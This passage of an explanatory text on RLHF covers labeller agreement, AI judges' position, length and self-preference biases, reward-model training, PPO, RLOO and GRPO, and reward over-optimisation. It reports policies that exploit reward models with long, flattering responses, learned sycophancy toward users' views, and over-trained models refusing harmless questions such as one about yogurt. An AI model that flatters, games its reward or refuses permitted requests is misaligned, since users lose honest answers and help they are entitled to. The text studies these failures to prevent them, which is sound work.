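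High agreement can also come from choosing like-minded people. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* points out that one of OpenAI's four criteria for selecting labellers was agreement with its own researchers. This probably didn't inflate the InstructGPT figures much, because a separate group of labellers, who had not taken the screening test and produced no training data, agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened labellers did. Ouyang and colleagues also trained reward models on the preferences of four fifths of their labellers and tested them on the rest. Accuracy was 69.6% for the held-out labellers, only slightly below the 72.4% for those used in training. But all the labellers came from the same few vendors, and Ouyang and colleagues describe the result as alignment with a specific group's preferences.

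### How an AI judge produces a label

Bai and colleagues introduced large-scale AI labelling. They wanted to train a harmless assistant with no human labels for harm, using only a short list of written principles, which they called a constitution. In the first stage, a model criticised and revised its own responses according to the principles, and the team fine-tuned it on the revisions. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each prompt and another model judged them.

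The judge received the conversation, one of 16 principles picked at random, and the two responses as options (A) and (B). Under one principle, the judge had to choose the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The team took the probabilities that the judge assigned to "(A)" and "(B)" and rescaled them to sum to one. They combined the resulting 182,831 labelled pairs with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

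They used the probabilities themselves as labels. If the judge gives the first response a probability $p$, the loss for a reward model with scores $r_1$ and $r_2$ is

$$-\,p \log \sigma(r_1 - r_2) \;-\; (1 - p) \log \sigma(r_2 - r_1)$$

The loss is lowest when σ(r₁ − r₂) equals $p$. For a label of 0.7, that means a reward gap of 0.85, while for a hard label of 1 the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. These soft labels worked much better than hard ones, probably because the judge's probabilities were fairly accurate estimates of how often it was right.

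Asking the judge to reason before answering improved its accuracy but made it overconfident, because its written reasoning usually settled on one option. Bai and colleagues therefore limited its probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6, which kept the target gap between the two responses' reward scores to at most 0.41. Without this limit, the trained model gave more extreme responses.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared AI labels with human ones in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback). Their judge, a model from Google's PaLM 2 family, read instructions, the prompt and both responses, wrote out its reasoning, and then gave probabilities for "1" and "2". The team repeated this with the responses in the opposite order and averaged the results. If the judge gives response C a probability of 0.8 when C comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, the label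 for C is 0.7. A judge that always gives the first response 0.9, whatever it contains, gives each response 0.9 in one order and 0.1 in the other, which average to 0.5.

### Agreement with people, and cost

The quality of AI labels depends on how well the judge recognises a good response. For summaries, Lee and colleagues' largest judge agreed with human labels 78% of the time, similar to the agreement between people on the same dataset. This comparison somewhat favours the judge, because the test included only pairs on which the human had been highly confident. With the best prompts, agreement was 69.1% for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness. The smallest judge reached only 62.7% on summaries. Some plausible improvements lowered agreement. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered it on summaries and helpfulness, and averaging over 16 sampled lines of reasoning lowered it on summaries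 to between 73% and 76%.

Lee and colleagues then trained policies on each kind of label. People preferred summaries from the policy trained on AI labels to those from the supervised model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the policy trained on human labels. The two policies tied in a direct comparison. On the harmlessness task, people rated 88% of responses harmless when the policy was trained on AI labels, against 76% with human labels. The policies trained on AI labels achieved these results even though reward models trained on AI labels predicted human choices less accurately than those trained on human labels (74.2% against 79.3% for summaries). Adding AI labels to human ones brought no further gain.

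The AI labels cost an estimated $0.06 each, against $0.67 for human labels, not counting the cost of training the people. The GPT-4o labels for Tülu 3 cost about $0.04 a prompt. Lambert describes how developers later used the same judges to evaluate finished models and, more recently, to score responses against rubrics during reinforcement learning.

More recent measurements of agreement vary widely. In *TaP*, agreement between people and AI judges was close to or above 80%, with a high of 90.33%, and AI judges agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. Awuni and colleagues found that a panel of four older open models matched the human consensus on only 57.1% of items, compared with 42.1% for always giving the most common verdict. Their items were harder because they allowed ties and compared models of similar ability. The high agreement between AI judges in *TaP* offers limited reassurance,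 because models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes, which makes a second AI judge a weak check on the first.

### Position, length and self-preference

AI judges are sensitive to the order of the responses. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the largest judge chose the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so for 56%. Awuni and colleagues found reversals in 55.4% of pairs overall, and in 78.8% for Gemma 2. Rates above 50% mean that the order itself is influencing the verdicts, because random guessing cannot explain them. If a judge prefers one response with probability $p$ regardless of its position, and its two verdicts are independent, it names different winners with probability $2p(1 - p)$, which is never more than 0.5.

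Swapping and averaging removes this bias but also loses information. Awuni and colleagues counted a pair as a tie whenever the judge's choice reversed after the swap, which discarded any real preference the judge had. Averaging probabilities loses less, because a judge that favours one position can still favour it more strongly when it holds the better response.

Length is harder to correct because longer answers are sometimes better. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places, after controlling for the model that wrote it and its position in the list. Some of that rise could be because longer answers were more complete. Ansari and colleagues also cite stronger evidence of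 bias from an experiment in which long responses still scored highly when paired with unrelated questions. Length affects people's judgements too. When Lee and colleagues corrected for it, both policies' win rates over the supervised model fell by 12 percentage points, to 59% for the policy trained on AI labels and 61% for the one trained on human labels.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four judges and found that all but one, Skywork, favoured longer responses. Policies trained on different judges' labels can therefore behave differently, even if the judges agree with people equally often overall.

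The third common bias is that judges favour their own writing. This is difficult to measure, because a model that writes the best answers should rank its own answers first. Ansari and colleagues therefore compared the rank a judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave that answer. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The difference was 2.94 places for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B. Claude Opus 5 ranked itself above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other judges also ranked its answers the best, so its bias was only 0.97 places.

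The judges in the main experiment showed this bias without seeing the models' names, so hiding the names does not prevent it. Showing the names reduced the bias slightly, by 0.09 places. Removing the rubric also made little difference, with an average bias of 1.26 places and 91.5% of pairs ordered the same way as before. A detailed rubric may therefore influence the labels less than its author expects. The results do not show which judges were right, because doctors had not finished reviewing the answers. A model whose answers and judgements both followed an unusual but correct standard of good medicine would look biased on this measure.

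Earlier judges varied more in their biases. *UDA* (2025) found that some overrated their own answers by up to 90% on one benchmark, while others underrated theirs by up to 38%. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges favoured other models from their own family after controlling for quality, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

Awuni and colleagues found that judges favoured answers from their own model family in all four families tested, including Llama. Support for a model's answers was between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points higher from a judge in the same family than from the other judges. Familiarity seems to explain much of this. On average, judges assigned about twice the probability to each token of text from their own family as to tokens from other families, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%.

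Self-preference matters most in preference training when a pair contains responses from different models, as in many open datasets, because the labels then favour whichever model is related to the judge. A similar problem can arise when the policy was previously trained on data from the judge's model family. *Preference Leakage* (2025) shows that judges favour models trained on data from a related generator, especially on subjective questions. If both responses come from the current policy, their origin gives neither an advantage, but a judge that favours familiar text may still prefer the more conventional one.

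### Automatic measurements

A measurement can replace the judge when quality has a computable proxy. Translation researchers often score a translation by its similarity to a human one. In biology and robotics, the label may come from a laboratory assay or a simulator. Such scores are consistent and usually easy to repeat, but they can stop reflecting quality as the policy improves. Stiennon and colleagues tested ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written reference. It agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, which is chance level, on summaries from models trained with human feedback.

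### Random and systematic errors

Suppose tired labellers press the wrong button for 20% of pairs, chosen at random. Judges who would have preferred C to A with probability 0.881 now appear to do so with probability

$$0.8 \times 0.881 + 0.2 \times 0.119 = 0.729$$

The log-odds of 0.729 are 0.99, so the reward gap of 2 seems to have halved. The preference for B over A likewise falls from 0.731 to 0.639. C still ranks first and A last. Halving the rewards has the same effect as doubling beta, so the policy moves in the right direction but less far. The developer also needs more labels to see the order clearly. A developer who knows the error rate can undo the shrinkage, since (0.7285 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.881.

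A systematic error, by contrast, does not shrink as more labels are collected. Suppose every judge unconsciously adds 3 points to A's score because it is long and flattering. A now appears to have a reward of 3, compared with 2 for C and 1 for B, and judges choose A over C 73% of the time. More labels will only estimate that 73% more precisely. Training on them makes A, the worst response, the most favoured, and no one could detect the mistake from the labels alone.

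Flattery is one form of sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Labelling can produce sycophancy even if the labellers share no views. For example, users might rate responses to their own questions, with half of them holding one political opinion and half the opposite. If they all prefer responses that agree with them, the pooled data favours neither opinion but consistently rewards agreeing with whoever is asking. The model can earn this reward whenever the prompt reveals the user's opinion.

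Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many human errors are not random, although they are often assumed to be. They draw on decades of survey research in which people gave nearly unrelated answers to the same political question months apart, apparently because they had no settled opinion. Other people form a preference on the spot, and the wording or order of the options can sway it. In two datasets of human ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that labellers' inconsistencies leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent labellers changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

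These figures show that the choice of labellers matters, but they don't show that the remaining labellers are right. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checking labellers' consistency by repeating some items in later sessions, rewording others and varying the order. These checks cannot catch a labeller who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant "practical", because that labeller is consistent. Clearer instructions are a better remedy for that problem. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that many comparisons probably reflect stable preferences, especially those between responses that clearly differ in quality.

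### When one score per response is not enough

The Bradley-Terry model gives each response one score, so it cannot represent some patterns of preference. Suppose three labellers rank responses X, Y and Z from best to worst. The first ranks them X, Y, Z; the second Y, Z, X; and the third Z, X, Y. Each labeller is consistent, but the majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one.

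A win rate of two thirds corresponds to a reward gap of ln 2 = 0.69. If X is 0.69 above Y and Y is 0.69 above Z, then X is 1.39 above Z and should beat it 80% of the time, but X wins only a third of the time. If the dataset contains each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are all equal, and the model predicts a 50% win rate in every comparison. If nobody compared X with Z, the same model would rank X first and predict that it beats Z 80% of the time. The top-ranked response therefore depends on which pairs the developer collected. Raheja and Pochhi explain that a single person can also have cyclic preferences when different qualities decide different comparisons.

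Disagreement between groups causes a failure that is harder to notice. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer a short answer to a long one with a reward gap of 2, and the other 40% prefer the long answer just as strongly. In the pooled data, the short answer wins with probability 0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.119 = 0.576, which implies a gap of 0.31. The data would look the same if every labeller slightly preferred the short answer, but in fact they all have strong preferences. A majority vote on each pair makes this worse, because with enough voters the short answer wins nearly every time. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites evidence that majority votes under-represent some social groups in this way.

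Raheja and Pochhi report a theorem that pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify such hidden groups, whereas rankings of three or more responses can. Projects that collect full rankings and then break them into separate pairs may therefore be discarding the evidence they need. Developers can model several types of labeller, each with its own preferences, but they must still decide whose preferences the trained model should follow, or whether it should adapt to each user.

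### Recording ties and strength of preference

Some of the lost information is easy to keep. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, used two extensions of Bradley-Terry from the statistics of the 1960s and 1970s. The simpler one, by Rao and Kupper, assumes that a judge notices a difference only above some threshold α:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2 - \alpha)$$

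The probability of a tie is 1 minus the sum of the two win probabilities. Chen and colleagues set α to ln 3 ≈ 1.10, so that equally good responses tie half the time. In the toy case, C then beats A with probability 0.71, loses with probability 0.04 and ties with probability 0.25. The other extension, by Davidson, makes ties more likely when the responses are close in quality, without changing the ratio of the two win probabilities.

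In experiments on translation and summarisation, Chen and colleagues added near-ties to the training data. Performance fell when they labelled the slightly better response as the winner and used ordinary DPO. When they labelled the pairs as ties and used either extension, performance did not fall, and the policy stayed closer to the reference model. Both results make sense, because training on a tie favours keeping the two responses' relative probabilities as they are.

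Ratings provide more detail, by recording how much better the preferred response is. They help most when the gap is large. Under Bradley-Terry, reward gaps of 5 and 6 give win rates of 99.3% and 99.8%, and it takes a great many comparisons to tell those apart. A rating distinguishes them at once. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, propose two ways to use this. Let $m$ be the gap in DPO's implicit reward between the preferred and rejected responses, and $g$ the gap in their ratings. The two losses are

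$$-\log \sigma\!\left(m - \tfrac{\beta}{\beta_1}\, g\right) \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\log \sigma(m) + \frac{(g - m)^2}{2V}$$

The first, RDPO, makes the policy separate the two responses further when their ratings are further apart. The second, ML-RDPO, adds a penalty to the ordinary DPO loss when the policy's gap between the responses differs from the gap between their ratings. The numbers β₁ and V are smaller when the developer trusts the ratings more.

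DPO's error bound includes a term that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. Viano and colleagues prove that accurate ratings remove this term, and that the benefit persists when the ratings contain moderate errors. In tests with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, RDPO had the highest average win rate and ML-RDPO the second highest, ahead of ordinary DPO and several alternatives.

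These ratings often come from an AI judge and share its biases. They can also contradict the same judge's rankings. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the judges tested by Ansari and colleagues, rated its own answers 0.75 points lower (out of five) than other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. Judges also use the scale differently, so a one-point gap in one judge's ratings may not mean the same as a one-point gap in another's.

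### Policies that no other policy beats

Ties and ratings cannot represent a cycle, because they still assume one score per response. General preference models instead take two responses together and estimate the probability that the first would be preferred, without requiring these probabilities to fit a single ranking.

Without scores, there is no reward to maximise, so training needs a different goal. Nash learning from human feedback treats the problem as a game between two policies, each trying to produce the preferred response. It looks for a policy π* that wins at least half the time against every other policy π:

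$$P(\pi^* \text{ beats } \pi) \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{for all } \pi$$

In the cycle above, a policy that always answers X loses two thirds of the time to one that always answers Z. As in rock-paper-scissors, the only policy that no other beats gives each of X, Y and Z a third of the time. Against this mixture, every response wins half its comparisons.

This solves the problem of cycles but not that of divided groups. With the 60% who prefer short answers and the 40% who prefer long ones, the short answer wins 57.6% of comparisons. Without a KL penalty, the unbeaten policy always gives the short answer, and the minority never gets the long answers it prefers. A general preference model also learns from the same labels as a reward model, so if judges consistently choose the longer or more flattering response, the policy that wins most often will be long-winded and flattering too.

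## Training a reward model and optimising against it

RLHF uses the labelled pairs to train a reward model, which can then score responses that no judge has seen. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to produce responses with higher scores. The scores are only estimates, so if this training goes on too long, the policy starts to produce responses that the reward model scores too highly.

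### The reward model and its loss

A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number for the whole prompt and response instead of next-token probabilities. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from a supervised model. It had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, because this saved computation and training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

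For a prompt $x$ with preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the judge's choice. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.693. It falls to 0.127 if the preferred response scores 2 points higher, and rises to 2.127 if it scores 2 points lower. The gradient is about seven times as large when the preferred response scores lower (0.88 against 0.12), so training concentrates on pairs that the reward model orders wrongly.

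The loss depends only on differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores leaves it unchanged. A response that scores 3 is therefore not necessarily better than a response to a different prompt that scores 1. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all their scores so that human demonstrations averaged zero, but a single shift cannot make scores comparable across prompts.

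Developers measure a reward model's accuracy as the share of held-out pairs in which it gives the preferred response the higher score. Noisy labels limit this accuracy. In the toy case with responses A, B and C, even the true rewards would match only 88% of labels for C against A and 73% for each of the other two pairs. If the three pairs are equally common, a perfect reward model would be 78% accurate. Because of this limit, InstructGPT's accuracies of around 70% are better than they look.

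Benchmarks avoid this ceiling by using questions with clearer answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, most with one correct response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. The best model tested averaged 84.1%, but only 66.3% on precise instructions such as answering without the letter u. Some prompts, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow, have several right answers. A good reward model should score these about equally and well above any wrong one.

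### One iteration of reinforcement learning

The reinforcement learning stage needs prompts but no new labels. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts from OpenAI's customers. Each iteration has five steps:

1. The policy generates one or more responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model scores every complete response.
3. The training program subtracts the KL penalty from the score.
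4. It computes each response's advantage, which is how much better the response did than expected.
5. It updates the policy to make responses with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable.

For a given prompt, the third step gives each response $y$ the penalised reward

$$R(y) = r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

RLHF and DPO share the same objective, which is the reward minus a penalty for diverging from the reference model, averaged over the policy's own responses. Many implementations apply the penalty token by token and add the reward model's score at the last token.

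### The policy gradient

A response is a string of discrete tokens, so the training program cannot differentiate the score back through the sampling step. Policy-gradient methods avoid the problem with an identity. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, which gives

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(y)] = \sum_y R(y)\, \nabla \pi(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y)\big]$$

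The right-hand side is an average over the policy's responses, so a program can estimate it by sampling. (The penalty in $R$ also depends on the policy, but the extra term this creates averages to zero.) The simplest algorithm that does this is REINFORCE.

Replacing $R$ with the advantage $A = R - b$ leaves the average gradient unchanged, as long as the baseline $b$ does not depend on the sampled response, and can make the gradient estimate much less noisy. If every response to a prompt scores between 10 and 12, REINFORCE without a baseline makes any response it samples more probable, including the worst. With a baseline of 11, it makes the worst response less probable when it samples it.

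The toy case is small enough that we can compute the gradient exactly. Suppose the policy stores one adjustable number, called a logit, for each response, and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. The baseline is the average reward, 0.7. The gradient for each logit is the response's probability times its advantage, and the table shows a step of size 1.

| | A | B | C |
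|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Advantage | −0.7 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Change in logit | −0.35 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Probability after | 0.375 | 0.349 | 0.276 |

The average reward rises from 0.70 to 0.90. The KL penalty has no effect on this step because the policy still equals the reference model, but it matters from the second step. With beta at 1, C's penalised reward is now 2 − log(0.276/0.2) = 1.68, while A's has risen from 0 to 0.29. The second step moves the probabilities of A, B and C to 0.304, 0.349 and 0.347. Training settles at 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529, where all three penalised rewards equal 1.03, so every advantage is zero.

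### PPO: clipping and the value model

Generating text is slow, so it is wasteful to discard a batch after one update. Several updates on the same batch are risky, however, because they rely on samples from a policy that has since changed. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO to make this reuse safer. PPO tracks the ratio between each token's current probability and its probability when the policy generated it:

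$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

It then maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1 - \epsilon,\, 1 + \epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

The clip function holds the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, commonly 0.8 and 1.2. If C were a single token, the toy step would raise its ratio to 1.38. Under PPO, the objective stops rewarding increases in C's probability once it reaches 0.24, and decreases in A's once it reaches 0.40. Taking the minimum preserves the gradient when an update has moved a probability the wrong way, so if C's had fallen to 0.15, the objective would still push it back up.

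Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale on which a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Penalising KL divergence from the previous policy averaged at most 0.74. Training with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39.

PPO gets its baseline from a value model, a second network that predicts the reward still to come from the prompt and the tokens so far. Suppose the predicted reward is 1.0 after "It is" and 1.8 after "It is Paris". The token "Paris" then receives credit of 0.8, although the reward model has not yet scored anything. In general, if $V_t$ is the prediction just before token $t$ and $R_t$ the reward at that token, the advantage is

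$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\, \delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2 \delta_{t+2} + \dots, \qquad \delta_t = R_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

The developer chooses λ between 0 and 1. At 0, the advantage depends on the change in the value model's prediction from one token to the next, so it has little noise but includes the model's errors. At 1, the advantage is the total reward received from that token on, minus the value model's prediction, so it is noisier but unbiased.

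Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that most of this machinery is unnecessary for language models. Schulman and colleagues designed PPO for policies that start out random, whereas RLHF starts with a capable model that concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step, so updates are much less erratic. In their experiments, the highest-noise setting, λ = 1, produced the most reward, clipping took effect less than 5% of the time, and removing it made little difference. Plain policy-gradient training beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate across their models and datasets. It also uses less memory, since PPO can require four large models at once (the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model).

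### RLOO and GRPO: the group as a baseline

Without a value model, the baseline can come from other responses to the same prompt. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues brought to RLHF, samples $k$ responses and compares each reward with the average of the others:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k - 1} \sum_{j \ne i} R_j$$

Leaving out the response's own reward keeps the baseline independent of it, so the gradient estimate stays unbiased, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) also notes. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

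$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_k)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_k)}$$

Suppose the policy in the toy case samples A, A, B and C, with rewards 0, 0, 1 and 2. RLOO gives advantages of −1, −1, 0.33 and 1.67, and GRPO gives −0.90, −0.90, 0.30 and 1.51. The relative sizes within the group are the same, because RLOO's advantage is the reward's difference from the group average multiplied by $k/(k-1)$. The methods differ in how much weight they give one prompt relative to another. When a group's rewards are nearly equal, GRPO scales up its advantages until they are as large as any other group's, which also magnifies any noise in the scores.

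Both methods cancel the unknown constant in the scores for each prompt. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage and keeps PPO's clipping, but puts the KL penalty directly in the loss rather than in the reward. Lambert notes that developers often run it with far more samples per prompt than other methods, because it compares responses only within their group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per prompt to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 questions, which raised its accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on school mathematics problems and from 46.8% to 51.7% on competition problems.

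### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

A reward model's accuracy depends only on how it orders responses, but the policy gradient also depends on the gaps between their scores. For example, a reward model might score responses A, B and C at 0, 0.01 and 0.02, with large gaps only for nonsense that the policy never writes. It orders all three correctly, but one step of size 1 raises the true average reward only from 0.700 to 0.702. A second reward model scores them at 1, 0 and 2, wrongly placing A above B. It gets only two of the three pairs right, yet a step of the same size raises the true average to 0.725. Larger steps would solve the problem for one prompt, but the same step size has to suit every prompt.

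Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general version of this. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores over the policy's responses, and show that the time needed to gain a given amount of reward grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of that variance. A thousandfold fall in variance raises this minimum time tenfold. The same reward model can give widely different scores to one policy's responses and nearly equal scores to another's, so no reward model is best for every policy. The theory assumes exact gradients, and parts of it also assume a policy with one logit per response, but experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with it. In some experiments, training with a learned reward model that had higher variance produced a better policy than training with the true reward.

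Results from *RewardBench 2* show a similar gap between test accuracy and usefulness. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models for best-of-n sampling, which generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the responses they selected from 16 samples. The researchers then trained policies with PPO using 17 of the reward models. Very inaccurate reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark produced policies of about the same quality.

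Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse in training. They were built from Llama 3.1 Instruct, while the policy was the supervised version of Tülu 3, a different descendant of the same base model. Performance also dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used for PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a leading reward model's recipe to their own model instead of downloading the leading reward model.

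### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT with supervised training, reward modelling and PPO. They hired about 40 contractors, who ranked responses to 33,000 prompts. Most of these responses came from supervised models, and some came from policies already trained with PPO. The team initialised the value model as a copy of the reward model and applied the KL penalty at every token.

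Training with PPO alone lowered scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The InstructGPT team called this loss an alignment tax and greatly reduced it by mixing in updates that raised the likelihood of pretraining text. The final InstructGPT models were trained with these updates.

Labellers preferred responses from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good behaviour. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic responses than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but did no better on two tests of social bias. It still hedged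 at length on simple questions and accepted false premises.

Labellers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, so the policy had not merely learned the preferences of the people who trained it. Ouyang and colleagues also compared InstructGPT with two versions of GPT-3, each fine-tuned on a large collection of academic language tasks, and labellers preferred InstructGPT 78% and 79% of the time. This is partly because these collections consist largely of classification and question answering, while most customers wanted open-ended writing or ideas.

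### Over-optimisation

A reward model can be accurate on nearly everything the starting model writes and still steer the policy towards bad responses. Suppose the toy case has a fourth response, D, which is long and flattering nonsense. The starting model gives D a probability of 0.01, and the other probabilities are slightly lower than before. D's true reward is −2, but the reward model gives it 5 and scores the others correctly. Only about 3% of comparisons between two different samples would include D, so the mistake hardly affects the reward model's accuracy. The table shows the policies that maximise the objective as beta falls.

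| Policy | Probability of D | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| β = 2 | 0.07 | 1.32 | 0.80 |
| β = 1 | 0.35 | 2.62 | 0.18 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.94 | 4.81 | −1.78 |

The learned reward rises throughout, while the true reward rises a little and then falls sharply. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example, in which training favours an output that the starting model produces 2% of the time.

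Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have been too expensive, so the researchers used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a "gold" reward model instead. For each pair of responses, it labelled the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised against the smaller models, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and tracked the gold score.

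The learned score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. The gain in gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the reward model. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.2, for example, the best-of-n curve peaks at $d$ = 2.5 with a gain of 1.25, and by $d$ = 5 the whole gain is gone. The peak corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 samples. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to data from up to 1,000 samples, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

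Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher gold score, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so a KL limit that is safe for one method can't be assumed safe for the other.

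Gao and colleagues attribute the curve to two effects. If the learned score equals the true reward plus independent noise, selecting for high scores partly selects for noise. When the true reward and the noise follow bell curves of equal width, only half of any gain in score is real. The true reward then rises more slowly than the score, but this effect cannot make it fall. They think the fall comes mainly from responses unlike the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers are better within the usual range of lengths, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond that range.

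The gold model itself only imitates people. The experiment could not measure a second gap, which arises when people's labels don't reflect what they want.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe as neatly. In their theoretical model, true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the policy's KL divergence from its starting point is at most $K$, and the dataset has $M$ comparisons, the gain in true reward is at most

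$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that any particular response is a suitable answer to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the limit, so the sensible KL budget grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data, by about 0.69 each time the dataset doubles.

They tested this with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain rose in line with the square root of log $M$, which grows by only 40% as the number of comparisons grows 500-fold. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for this exact curve. They used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of stored samples that imitates KL-penalised reinforcement learning. The law has not yet been tested for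 policies trained by PPO or GRPO, or for human labels.

### Warning signs and remedies

A rising reward-model score doesn't show that training is going well, because it rises in both good and bad runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends judging the final system by held-out human judgements, along with adversarial prompts and safety tests. An easier check during training is to score the policy's answers with a second reward model that it has never been trained against. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes policies, trained with a heavy weight on harmlessness, that refused to answer questions such as "What are the health benefits of yogurt?" The reward model used in training scored these refusals highly, but the second one penalised them. Answers that keep getting longer are another sign that training is going badly. Gao and colleagues saw policies write very long responses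 where short ones would have been better.

When an independent measure starts to fall, the simplest remedy is to stop training and keep an earlier version of the policy. A stronger KL penalty may work no better. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it raised the learned score reached at a given KL divergence but did not improve the gold score, although they warn that this result may be sensitive to other training settings. Ahmadian and colleagues nevertheless consider the penalty crucial, because text becomes less coherent without it. The two views are compatible if what matters is limiting how far the policy moves in total, whether by a penalty or by stopping early.

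Developers can also train several reward models and use their lowest score, or their average minus a penalty for disagreement. If four models scored D at −2 and one scored it at 5, either method would give D a negative score, so the policy would not be rewarded for producing it. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that such ensembles reduce over-optimisation. Ensembles cannot eliminate it, because models trained on the same labels often make the same mistakes.

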